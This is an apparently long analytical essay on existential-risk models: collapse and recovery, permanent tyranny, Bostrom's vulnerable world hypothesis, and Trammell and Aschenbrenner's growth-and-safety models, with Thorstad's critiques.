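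An average quality of 10% means 10% of the best feasible future, not of the present, so survival can still be important. If the best feasible century is worth a billion v, a century of average quality is worth 100 million v. Assuming the average future instead of the best one divides the estimate by ten, which is a small change compared with the differences between growth models. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody knows what the best feasible future would be like. The worlds that an action saves may also be worse than average, because a society that comes close to destroying itself may be worse at building a good future.

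Very different prospects can have the same average value. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 25% chance of a future worth 100, a 60% chance of one worth nothing, and a 15% chance of one worth −100, in which suffering outweighs everything good. The average is again 10. Turning the terrible futures into worthless ones would raise it to 25, a much larger gain than making survival certain would bring. If the chance of a terrible future rose above 25% while the chance of an excellent one stayed the same, the average would be negative and survival would do more harm than good.

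People who fear such futures point out that our descendants might take animals with miserable lives to other planets, or build machines that suffer. The usual reply is that many people try to create happiness and almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake, so the very best futures are more likely than the very worst. This is a reasonable argument about what people intend, but people can also cause suffering without wanting it. Much of the suffering on today's farms is a side effect of producing cheap food.

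If the future is bad on balance, a later fall in risk lowers the value of reducing risk now. Suppose the next two centuries are each worth v and each carry a 20% risk, and every later century is worth −0.5v. If the risk stays at 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth almost nothing, because the good and bad centuries it adds nearly cancel out. If risk instead falls to 0.01% after two centuries, the cut is worth about −80v, because it makes a very long and bad future more likely.

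## Catastrophes short of extinction and the chance of recovery

In nearly all the models so far, humanity is either alive or extinct. But a catastrophe could destroy civilisation and leave survivors, who might rebuild it or might live with simple technology until they go extinct. Civilisation could also continue under a government so bad, and so hard to remove, that the future is worth little.

Thorstad gives three reasons for modelling only extinction. First, many of the estimates he criticises do the same, and he wants to avoid accusations of manipulating the assumptions. Second, on many views, little of value would follow an existential catastrophe that people survived, so including such catastrophes would change little. Third, including them would complicate the models.

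He shares his opponents' assumption, which makes the comparison fair, but both sides could be wrong. The claim about value is plausible for catastrophes that meet Bostrom's definition, because these permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. It fails for a collapse that people recover from, which is not an existential catastrophe by that definition and may be more likely than extinction. It also fails for futures that are worse than nothing. Modelling these cases need not add much complexity, because one extra condition is enough to show most of the effect.

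### A model with collapse and recovery

Suppose the present perilous era can end in security with probability s, in extinction with probability x, or in collapse with probability c, and that these add up to one. After a collapse, people rebuild with probability q and enter a new perilous era with the same odds. Otherwise they never rebuild, and eventually die out. Let P be the chance that humanity ever reaches security. It can get there directly, or it can collapse, rebuild and have the same chance again, so

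P = s + cqP

which gives

P = s/(1 − cq)

As an illustration, if s is 60%, x is 10%, c is 30% and q is 80%, then P is 0.6/0.76, or 79%. Treating every collapse as extinction would give 60%, and assuming people always rebuild would give 86%.

Just after a collapse, the chance of reaching security is qP, or 63%. The collapse has lowered that chance by 16 percentage points, while extinction would lower it by all 79, so the loss from a collapse is 20% of the loss from extinction. In this model the share is 1 − q, whatever the other probabilities are.

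A collapse is worse if the rebuilt civilisation has poorer prospects than ours. Suppose it has only a 50% chance of ever reaching security. Our present chance of reaching security is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 72%. After a collapse it would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A collapse therefore lowers the chance by 32 percentage points, which is 44% of the 72 points lost in an extinction.

We can use these shares to test Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars. If the war that kills 99% of people causes a collapse, and we consider only the distant future, Parfit is right that the step from that war to extinction matters more than the step from peace to that war, as long as a collapse is less than half as bad as extinction.

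The time of perils hypothesis is still necessary even if people can recover from a catastrophe. If risk never falls, s and P are both zero, however reliably people rebuild.

### Whether people would survive and rebuild

For civilization to recover, some people must survive the collapse and their descendants must regain advanced technology. Most of the evidence is about survival. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, water and government, for more than six months. She judges how likely such a collapse would be to lead to extinction within about a generation.

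| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction as a direct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| Between 99.999% and 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% |

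She is optimistic mainly because a population of 100 to 1,000 could be enough to repopulate the Earth. Survivors would also have the food, tools and fuel that the dead left behind. She expects violent competition over these supplies, which would last billions of people a year at most but might last a much smaller population a decade. People could use that time to learn to farm and fish, and one or two billion subsistence farmers already know how to grow food by hand.

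Some cases point the other way. European explorers starved in places where local people lived well, as Franklin's expedition did in the Arctic. But survivors of a modern collapse would have books, and Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the information such expeditions had lacked.

Survivors would probably live in many scattered groups, which also lowers the chance of extinction. If eight million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all die out is about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000, with the same 99% chance each, the chance that all die out is 45%. Like Eubanks's calculation for the hard drives, this one works only if failures are independent, and an engineered disease that is still spreading could reach every group.

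Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step. She spent no more than about ten hours on individual questions such as food, violence and radiation, though few people have spent longer. As 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out, governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their country probably no longer exists.

Her analysis covers only survival over a few decades, so it doesn't give a value for q. Sasha Cooper's *Fruit picking as an existential risk* quotes an estimate from the notes to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. The Industrial Revolution ran on coal, and a society without easily accessible coal would have to industrialise using wood, water and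 wind. Assuming a rebuilt civilisation had the same prospects as ours, a collapse would lose about 5% as much expected value as extinction if the chance of recovery were 95%, and a little over 10% as much if it were just below 90%.

Historical collapses provide little evidence about survival or rebuilding after a global disaster. *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection that includes a chapter by Haydn Belfield on recovery and existential risk, gathers cases of societies that fell and of others that came through disasters. Roman's survey of the subject, *Theories and Models*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity. A state can collapse in this sense while most of its people survive and its neighbours preserve its knowledge, but after a global collapse there would be no intact neighbours.

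People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost it would probably invent it again. It is harder to judge whether they would industrialize again. The Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread, so we can't know whether a second society would have industrialized on its own.

In the comments on Rodriguez's analysis, one reader expected most collapsed societies to recover well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. Another called this incredibly optimistic, because our own development used up cheap resources such as fossil fuels and rock phosphorus, which is needed for fertiliser. Survivors would inherit scrap metal and libraries, but much specialised knowledge exists only in digital form or in the heads of a few experts, and unpowered drives can lose their data within years or decades.

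### Whether a rebuilt civilisation would be less likely to succeed

Cooper argues that most work on collapse addresses the wrong question. A civilisation that regains our technology also regains our dangers, so we need to know how likely it is to survive them. Writing as Arepo (2023) in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, Cooper gives reasons to expect a different chance the second time. A rebuilt civilisation would have to survive its own equivalents of the Cuban Missile Crisis just to reach our present position. It would lack most of our fossil fuels, but it might learn from the catastrophe to be more careful.

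Cooper later built calculators that combine a user's estimates of how likely civilisation is to go extinct or to move between preindustrial life, industrial life, a perilous era and settlement of other planets and stars. Success means settling other star systems, which Cooper treats as equivalent to security. With the tentative inputs in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, present civilisation has a 52% chance of success, a civilisation in a later perilous era has 28%, and one that has fallen to preindustrial technology has 23%. Falling to preindustrial technology therefore reduces the chance of success 56% as much as extinction would, which is enough to reverse Parfit's ordering.

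Most of that loss would remain even if survivors were certain to rebuild. The figures imply that preindustrial survivors have about an 82% chance of reaching a new perilous era (23/28). If they were certain to reach it, their chance of success would still be only 28%, and the loss would be 47% as large as the loss from extinction. Cooper admits that all the inputs are guesses. A commenter on *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a proposal for similar work, doubted that we could learn much from such models beyond what we assume. This model does at least show that the guess that matters most is the survivors' chance of success after they reach a new perilous era.

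*Fruit picking as an existential risk* gives a reason why a civilisation that rebuilds after a collapse would have a lower chance of getting through the perilous era. Each civilisation uses the resources that are easiest to reach, so the next one needs more effort and time to make the same progress. If r is the yearly risk of collapse and the era lasts N years, the chance of getting through it is (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. To account for the extra time, Cooper multiplies N by a factor called friction after each collapse.

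Cooper dates our own era from the first nuclear weapons in 1945. In the most optimistic case it lasts 120 years, and we have survived 80 of them. A rebuilt civilisation would have to start this period again from the beginning. The table applies the formula to this case and gives the loss from a collapse as a share of the loss from extinction.

| Civilisation | Years still at risk | Chance of success at 0.1% a year | Cost of a collapse | Chance of success at 0.3% a year | Cost of a collapse |
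|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 40 | 96% | | 89% | |
| Rebuilt, no friction | 120 | 89% | 8% | 70% | 21% |
| Rebuilt, friction of 1.4 | 170 | 84% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| Rebuilt, friction of 4 | 480 | 62% | 36% | 24% | 73% |
| Rebuilt, friction of 16 | 1,920 | 15% | 85% | 0.3% | over 99% |

In the table, a collapse is harmful even without friction, because humanity has to repeat the 80 years of danger it has already survived. With a friction of 16, one collapse is almost as bad as extinction. Cooper thinks the friction is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude, and bases the examples loosely on how much energy various sources return for the energy used to obtain them.

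Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested informally that later civilisations might find progress as easy as we did, because we have left so much refined material behind. Cooper replies that much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years, and that recycling losses would use up most of it after a couple of centuries of industrial use. Scrap would therefore help a society that rebuilds quickly more than one that takes a thousand years.

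A more basic problem is that the formula assumes risk builds up with each year. That suits the danger of nuclear war, which lasts as long as the weapons do. But some dangers come with each new invention, and a civilisation that invents more slowly meets them less often. If all the risk were of this kind, friction would lengthen the perilous era without raising its total risk. The formula also counts only success in the next civilisation and ignores any later attempts, which can greatly exaggerate the loss from a collapse. If people could always rebuild and try again, the loss would drop to zero without friction, and from 32% to about 7% with a friction of 1.4 and a yearly risk of 0.3%. With a friction of 4 or more, later attempts are so unlikely to succeed that including them changes the figures little. The formula also leaves out the chance that people never rebuild, and including it would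 increase the estimated loss.

The centuries of preindustrial life between civilisations would add little extinction risk. Ord estimates natural risk at about 0.01% per century, so ten such centuries would carry about a 0.1% chance of extinction, though a small and scattered population might be more vulnerable. Repeating the perilous era would add much more risk. If risk in that era is 20% per century, and a collapse forces humanity through two more dangerous centuries instead of one, its chance of reaching safety falls from 80% to 64%, even if it is certain to rebuild.

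Smaller setbacks also prolong the period of danger. In an example from Cooper's *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2%, and an economic depression delays progress by ten years. The delay adds about a 2% chance of collapse. If a collapse lowers the chance of long-term success by a fifth, the depression lowers that chance by about 0.4% in relative terms.

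Repeated collapse also complicates the calculation because each collapse is evidence of how dangerous our world is. Suppose we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds. In the safer one, a perilous era ends in security 90% of the time and in collapse 10% of the time. In the more dangerous one, it ends in security 30% of the time, extinction 20% and collapse 50%. If q is 80% in both, our overall chance of reaching security is 74%, and after a collapse it would be only 46%. That fall is 37% as large as the fall from extinction, but the collapse causes only part of it. The rest comes from learning that we probably live in the dangerous world, where the chance was 50% all along. In each world, the collapse itself removes just a fifth of the chance. Calculations of the value of preventing a collapse should include only the part of the fall that the collapse causes.

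### Preventing extinction or building resilience

Cooper concludes that reducing the risk of lesser catastrophes may be almost as urgent as reducing the risk of extinction. One reader of *Fruit picking as an existential risk* replied that this depends on the numbers. In the small model, the numbers that matter are d, the harm of a collapse as a fraction of the harm of extinction, and k, how many times as likely a collapse is as extinction. Cutting either risk by the same proportion does equal good when kd = 1. A collapse that did 20% as much harm as extinction would therefore have to be five times as likely, and one that did 44% as much harm would have to be 2.3 times as likely.

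In the small model, collapse is three times as likely. The next table shows how much several actions change the chance of ever reaching security, in percentage points. The figures hold if each action affects only the present era or the first recovery from it, and if averting a catastrophe leaves humanity with its usual prospects.

| Action | Rebuilt civilisation has the same chance as ours (79%) | Rebuilt civilisation has a 50% chance |
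|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cut the risk of collapse from 30% to 27% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cut the risk of failing to rebuild from 20% to 18% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cut a rebuilt civilisation's risk of failure by a tenth | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Preventing extinction does the most good if a rebuilt civilisation would do as well as ours. If its prospects are much worse, it is better to prevent collapse or improve those prospects. Helping people rebuild is then less valuable, because the new civilisation would probably fail.

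The likelihood of a collapse is as uncertain as the harm it would do. In a reply to the same reader, Cooper supposed a yearly risk of 1% to 2%, which gives a 10% to 33% risk over the next ten to twenty years. If a collapse is a tenth as bad as extinction, that is equivalent to a 1% to 3% risk of extinction. But Cooper's highest estimate, 1.6% a year, is based mostly on how close the world has come to nuclear war since 1945, and a nuclear war need not destroy civilisation. The lower figures in *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, 0.1% and 0.3% a year, would give a 1% to 6% risk of collapse over the same period, equivalent to about a 0.1% to 0.6% risk of extinction.

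Resilience measures affect different parts of the model. Backup power and spare parts for essential machinery might stop a disaster from becoming a collapse. Food reserves, and crops that tolerate cold and drought, would help people survive a collapse. Technical manuals on paper or microfilm, which can last for centuries, could help their descendants rebuild. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, considers archives useful but less important than preparation by states, because individuals lack the resources and infrastructure needed for recovery.

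If MacAskill is right that recovery is at least 95% likely, making it more likely would help little. With the other numbers unchanged, making the first recovery certain would add only about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of reaching security. Measures that make a rebuilt civilisation safer could add more.

Resource depletion would change the priorities again. If each collapse makes the next attempt much harder, then, as *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* points out, humanity is limited by the number of attempts it gets rather than by time. Cooper infers that saving resources for later civilisations might do more good than speeding up their recovery, and that a nuclear war, which destroys buildings and machines, could be worse than a pandemic that leaves them standing. Ways to save resources include burning less fossil fuel and recovering phosphorus from sewage. If later attempts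 are nearly as good as the first, humanity might have hundreds of them. Even slight but lasting harm, such as a build-up of toxic metals, could then do great damage by making every attempt a little less likely to succeed.

### Survival under a permanent tyranny

A world government that controlled everyone and could not be overthrown might protect humanity from extinction very well. It would then be a success in a model that includes only extinction risk, with low risk and an enormous future. Ord's definition of existential security excludes such a government, but the formula for V<sub>SAFE</sub> does not, because it gives the value v to every century that humanity survives.

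We can add tyranny to the small model as another way for the perilous era to end. Suppose it has a 5% chance, which lowers the chance of security from 60% to 55%. The chance of ever reaching a good and secure future then falls from 79% to 72%. If life under the tyranny is worth nothing overall, the tyranny's arrival is as great a loss as extinction. If life under it is worth a tenth as much as a good future, the loss is 86% as great as the loss from extinction, and if it is worth half as much, 34%. If it is as bad as the good future is good, the loss is about two and a half times as great as the loss from extinction.

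MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* against treating possible futures as either close to the best or nearly worthless. They argue that people can also change the distant future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. A regime that left half the value of the future intact might not count as an existential catastrophe, but preventing it could still matter a great deal.

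Permanence is hard to achieve, however. Suppose extinction risk is 0.01% per century and the regime has a 1% chance per century of falling. It would last about a hundred centuries on average, far longer than any government in history, but there would be a 99% chance that it fell before humanity died out. If a good and secure society replaced it, the tyranny would have removed only about 1% of the value of the future. To remove half of that value, its chance of falling would have to be as low as the extinction risk, 0.01% per century.

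Past totalitarian governments had foreign enemies, ageing leaders and officials who could turn against them. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies, and advanced AI might remove its dependence on officials and soldiers. Cooper lists long-lasting totalitarian government first among the things that *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* captures badly, because its model mainly tracks technology.

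The possibility of tyranny also affects how we should judge efforts to prevent extinction. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raises the risk of permanent tyranny by the same amount. The system has no net benefit if life under the tyranny would be worth nothing, and it does harm if that life would be worse than nothing. In a model that includes only extinction, the system would still appear beneficial.

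## Whether technology, growth and wisdom bring risk down

If new technology created today's danger, more of it could add to the danger, so anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why. Apart from space settlement and advanced AI, there are four common explanations: dangerous inventions will run out, defences will improve, rich societies will pay for safety, and humanity will become wiser.

### The urn of inventions

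In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly through luck.

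In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which few groups other than governments can obtain. If physicists had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and an electric current, a few people would have destroyed cities, and no government could have stopped them all.

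Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop their citizens from breaking the law, no world authority can restrain states, and motives vary so much that at least a few people would use any weapon. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

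| Type | How devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so easy to make that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear explosives made from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a weapon first | Arsenals that reward a surprise attack |
| 2b | Very many people gain from small harms that add up | A climate far more sensitive to carbon than ours |
| 0 | Inventors set off a hidden danger by accident | A bomb test that ignites the atmosphere |

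The remedies have serious drawbacks. Governments could restrict research or try to change people's motives, but Bostrom doubts that either would be enough. Type 1 vulnerabilities require policing that can stop almost anyone before they cause a catastrophe, and he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Type 2 vulnerabilities require a world authority that can restrain states. These powers would also make it easier to establish a permanent tyranny.

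Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The hypothesis is about the devastation of civilization, which includes more than existential catastrophe. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade. The hypothesis allows that humanity could escape this danger, so it is compatible with a time of perils. But if it is true, technical progress alone will not make humanity safe.

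### How the danger could run out

If the urn never empties, risk stays constant, as in the Simple Model. If inventors draw 100 important balls per century and each has a 1 in 450 chance of being black, the risk is 20% per century forever. If only 300 balls remain, humanity has a 51% chance of surviving them all, and no new invention can threaten it afterwards. A ceiling on technology, which Ord thinks is possible, would also end the risk from new inventions, but in both cases the old dangers would remain.

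Defences might deal with those. In his reply to Thorstad, Shulman lists several reasons to expect existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries, some of which don't depend on AI or space:

- Wealth and technology would protect humanity from natural disasters.
- Cheap and widespread detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop dangerous pathogens.
- Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would be able to withstand a nuclear winter.
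- Cheap local production would shorten supply chains, so industry could regrow after a disruption.

The second item would help against one of the worst scenarios for a connected world, an engineered disease that infects most people before anyone falls ill. Doctors who wait for symptoms would miss it, but routine tests of air and waste water might detect it. The fourth item would make a disaster less likely to turn into a lasting collapse. However, machines that let a village make its own medicines might also let a few people make weapons, which is Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability.

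By Ord's estimates, if such defences removed all the risk from engineered pandemics (3%), climate change (0.1%) and natural hazards (0.01%), more than 13 percentage points of his one in six total would remain, ten of them from AI. Even if defences against pathogens stopped 99% of the pandemics that would otherwise be existential catastrophes, the risk from pandemics would fall from 3% to 0.03% per century, which is still three times the 0.01% that the strong version of the hypothesis allows for all dangers together.

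One of Thorstad's readers thought that reductions of this size should not surprise us, because engineers often make failures thousands of times less likely, as they have in aircraft, and civilisation should be harder to destroy than an aeroplane. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes. Nobody could study human extinction afterwards, although we might learn some of the same lessons from near misses and smaller disasters.

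### When speed makes humanity safer

If a dangerous period will end once technology has advanced far enough, whether it is best to get through it quickly depends on how the risk arises. State risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while the weapons exist. Moving faster reduces this risk by shortening the exposure, just as a soldier under fire is safer running across open ground. Transition risk comes from making a change, such as testing a new kind of weapon for the first time. Speed alone does not reduce it, because the same change still has to be made, much as a soldier crossing a minefield has to take the same dangerous steps at any pace.

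Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this mathematically. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The total state risk over a stretch of technology is the sum, over every small advance, of the hazard rate multiplied by the time the advance takes:

∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)<sup>−1</sup> dA

Doubling the pace of technological progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the total hazard. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving a dangerous period that lasts 200 years and a 90% chance of surviving one that lasts 100 years.

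The model includes transition risk by letting the hazard also rise with the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Without any change in policy, doubling the pace then multiplies the total risk by 2<sup>ζ−1</sup>. The total halves if ζ is zero, which is pure state risk, and stays the same if ζ is one, as when each experiment carries the same risk no matter when people do it. The total doubles if ζ is two, which could happen if simultaneous experiments interfere with each other or if regulators can't keep up.

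Stopping progress altogether would make the world safe if all the danger lay in new experiments, but it would make the danger permanent if it lay in technology that already exists. Reversing progress would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

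The present probably involves both kinds of risk. Ord's one in six covers the whole century, and much of it comes from technologies nobody has built yet, so the risk from what already exists must be lower. Suppose it is 1% per century. If humanity stopped inventing today, it could expect to survive 99 more centuries. If it carried on, it would face Ord's one in six this century, and could expect to last longer than that only if risk then fell below about 0.84% per century. Leaving aside the other benefits of growth, the case for carrying on therefore depends on a modest version of the time of perils hypothesis.

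### Why richer societies might buy safety

The first version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner drafted alone in 2019 and published as a working paper in 2020, gives an economic reason to expect risk to fall. In the 2019 draft, workers produce either consumption goods or safety goods, which include laboratory protection, pollution control and treaties against nuclear proliferation. Scientists do research for one sector or the other. The hazard rate at time t is

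δ<sub>t</sub> = δ × C<sub>t</sub><sup>ε</sup> × H<sub>t</sub><sup>−β</sup>

Here C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and δ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. When consumption grows by 1%, risk rises by about ε%, and when safety output grows by 1%, risk falls by about β%. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. Doubling both sectors then raises risk by 7%. To keep risk steady while consumption doubles, safety output has to grow to about two and a half times its original level.

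If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, risk falls towards zero when the exponent β is larger than ε and grows without limit when ε is larger. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger, because risk seems to have risen over the past century even though people have spent a growing share of output on safety. He could not find good data on that spending.

Risk can still fall in this case if the share devoted to safety keeps rising, and the model gives a reason why it should. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they already have. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

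ūc<sup>γ−1</sup> + 1/(1 − γ)

where c is consumption per person, ū is a constant, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Aschenbrenner sets γ at 1.5 and assumes that a year of life is now worth four years of consumption. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year would then value an extra year at $80,000. If consumption quadrupled to $80,000, an extra year would be worth ten years of consumption, or $800,000. This happens however little people care about later generations.

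As the value of life rises, society moves workers, and later scientists, into safety work. Risk keeps rising at first because the whole economy is growing, but eventually safety grows fast enough to outweigh this and risk falls exponentially. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety". The resulting inverted U is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a similar curve for pollution, which some economists think rises as countries industrialise and falls once they are rich.

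When ε is larger than β, the result requires two conditions. First, γ must be greater than one, which most of the evidence Aschenbrenner cites supports. Second, (ε − β)/β must be smaller than the percentage growth in output per person that results from 1% population growth, which he takes to be between 0.5% and 2%. With his exponents, the ratio is 0.33, which meets the condition. But if ε were 0.5 and β slightly below 0.33, the condition would fail at the low end of that range, and catastrophe would be certain whatever people did. Aschenbrenner considers this case "surprisingly possible".

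In his simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, and humanity has a 19.3% chance of avoiding a self-made catastrophe forever. That is as much risk as 1,600 years at today's hazard, so the perilous period is much longer than the few centuries Parfit had in mind. A reader in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the graphs cover hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100.

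Even a slow decline in risk can make reducing it now very valuable. In the simulation, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of permanent survival. But pessimists assume a higher starting hazard. If we scale up the whole hazard curve so that today's hazard is 20% per century, the chance of permanent survival falls from 19.3% to about 2.5%.

Aschenbrenner also simulates 30 years of faster growth, caused by the population growing at 2% a year instead of 1%. The hazard is higher than it would otherwise have been for hundreds of years, so anyone measuring it then would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people sooner become rich enough to care about safety, so the total risk is lower and the chance of permanent survival rises to 20.8%. If the population instead grows at 2% for 40 years and then not at all for the next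 40, the chance falls by 0.17 percentage points.

### What the later version changes

In the 2024 version, technology itself creates the danger. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace safety goods with a policy variable. Technology A determines how much people could consume, and they choose the share x that they actually consume, so C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

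δ<sub>t</sub> = δ̄ × A<sub>t</sub><sup>α</sup> × x<sub>t</sub><sup>β</sup>

In this formula, δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. While people are poor, the best policy is to consume everything, and risk rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the best policy is to give up a growing share of what they could consume. If γ is greater than one, risk then falls fast enough that humanity has a chance of surviving permanently.

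The example in Trammell and Aschenbrenner sets α at 1, β at 2 and γ at 1.5, with technology growing by 2% a year. The hazard is now about 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year while consumption still grows by 0.8%. Humanity has about a 65% chance of permanent survival, but at that long-run rate the hazard would take about 1,700 years to fall from 0.1% a year to 0.01% per century. The planner in the example also spends nothing on safety until risk peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this is unappealing, but a small change to the formula removes it without affecting the long-run results.

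The new model gives a more general argument for faster progress. A sudden ten-year advance in technology removes ten years of risk from the curve, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points in the example. Any lasting acceleration lowers total state risk if survival is possible, and does no harm if catastrophe is certain anyway. Expecting faster growth can also lower risk immediately, because a better future is worth more sacrifice now.

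Stagnation makes an eventual catastrophe certain, and slow growth can have the same effect. With the numbers in the example, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have a chance of surviving permanently, so improving by the same amount every year would not be enough. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. They criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which it can't be if any risky technology already exists.

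These results assume that progress is balanced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology grows as a power of time while protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard is (1 + t)<sup>k</sup> × (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>, where k sets the pace of the dangerous technology. If k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is about 14%. Speeding up only the dangerous technology, so that k is 1.5, makes the total infinite and the chance of survival zero. The argument therefore doesn't support speeding up every technology. Research on vaccines may be much safer to accelerate than research that makes pathogens easier to engineer.

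Acceleration could raise or lower transition risk, though good policy widens the range of cases in which it lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that acceleration raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds enough danger. Both conditions could hold today.

### Thorstad's objections

*High risk, low reward* calls the growth model one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis but raises several doubts about Aschenbrenner's first version. One is that consumption drives risk in the model, whereas pessimists mainly fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Thorstad also argues that we can't replace consumption with technology in the formula, because technology is an input to both sectors and a result proved for outputs may not hold for inputs.

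The later version answers this objection. Its hazard rises with technology if people keep consuming the same share of what they could consume, and it still produces the inverted U.

Thorstad's second doubt is that safety research can itself be dangerous. With present technology, extra workers could stockpile food against an asteroid impact but could not prevent one. Preventing one would require the ability to deflect asteroids, and Ord, like Sagan, worries that people could use this ability as a weapon. The same problem could arise in biology if researchers create dangerous pathogens to design vaccines.

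The later version only assumes an answer to this. It allows new technology to be dangerous on balance, but it requires β to be greater than α, so that when technology advances, people can always lower the hazard by keeping their consumption at its old level and spending all the extra output on safety. If β is no greater than α, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this openly, but they don't show whether β is in fact greater than α. Spending might buy little safety against a type 1 vulnerability, because a single failure anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

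Thorstad's third doubt is about the model's assumption that a single planner chooses the best policy for everyone. Safety is a global public good, so every country benefits whoever pays for it, and each prefers to leave the cost to others. Elections and cognitive biases also favour the near future. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter quotes Shulman's similar objection that the model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. Aschenbrenner had already warned that his curve did not predict what any particular country would do.

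The later version still has this problem. In its example, policymakers count only a twentieth of the loss from a catastrophe, as a country with 5% of the world's people might. Spending on safety then starts about a century later than under the best policy, when the hazard has already risen above 1% a year. From then on, the hazard is more than ten times as high as under the best policy, and the chance of permanent survival falls from 65% to about 2% or 3%. Growth still makes people willing to pay for safety eventually, but humanity probably doesn't survive until then.

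### Wisdom

If existential risk comes from how people make decisions, humanity might reduce it by becoming wiser. Sagan warned that a species that gathers "only power and not wisdom" will surely destroy itself. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad does not consider this hope unreasonable, but he notes that such trends are moderate and familiar, while the strong version of the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

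Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still growing up. It could acquire what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity, even if individual people became no better, because a group can have qualities that its members lack. Thorstad replies that Ord says little about why humanity would acquire these virtues or how they would lower risk so much and so soon, and he tests two of them himself.

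The first is unity under a world government, which would count everyone's benefit from preventing a catastrophe, whereas a national government counts only its own citizens' share. Thorstad writes that uniting nations could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, because many nations have at least 5% of the world's population. Only India and China have that share, and the factor would be about 24 for the United States and over 100 for Britain. Even these factors are far below the 2,000-fold fall in risk needed to bring 20% per century down to 0.01%.

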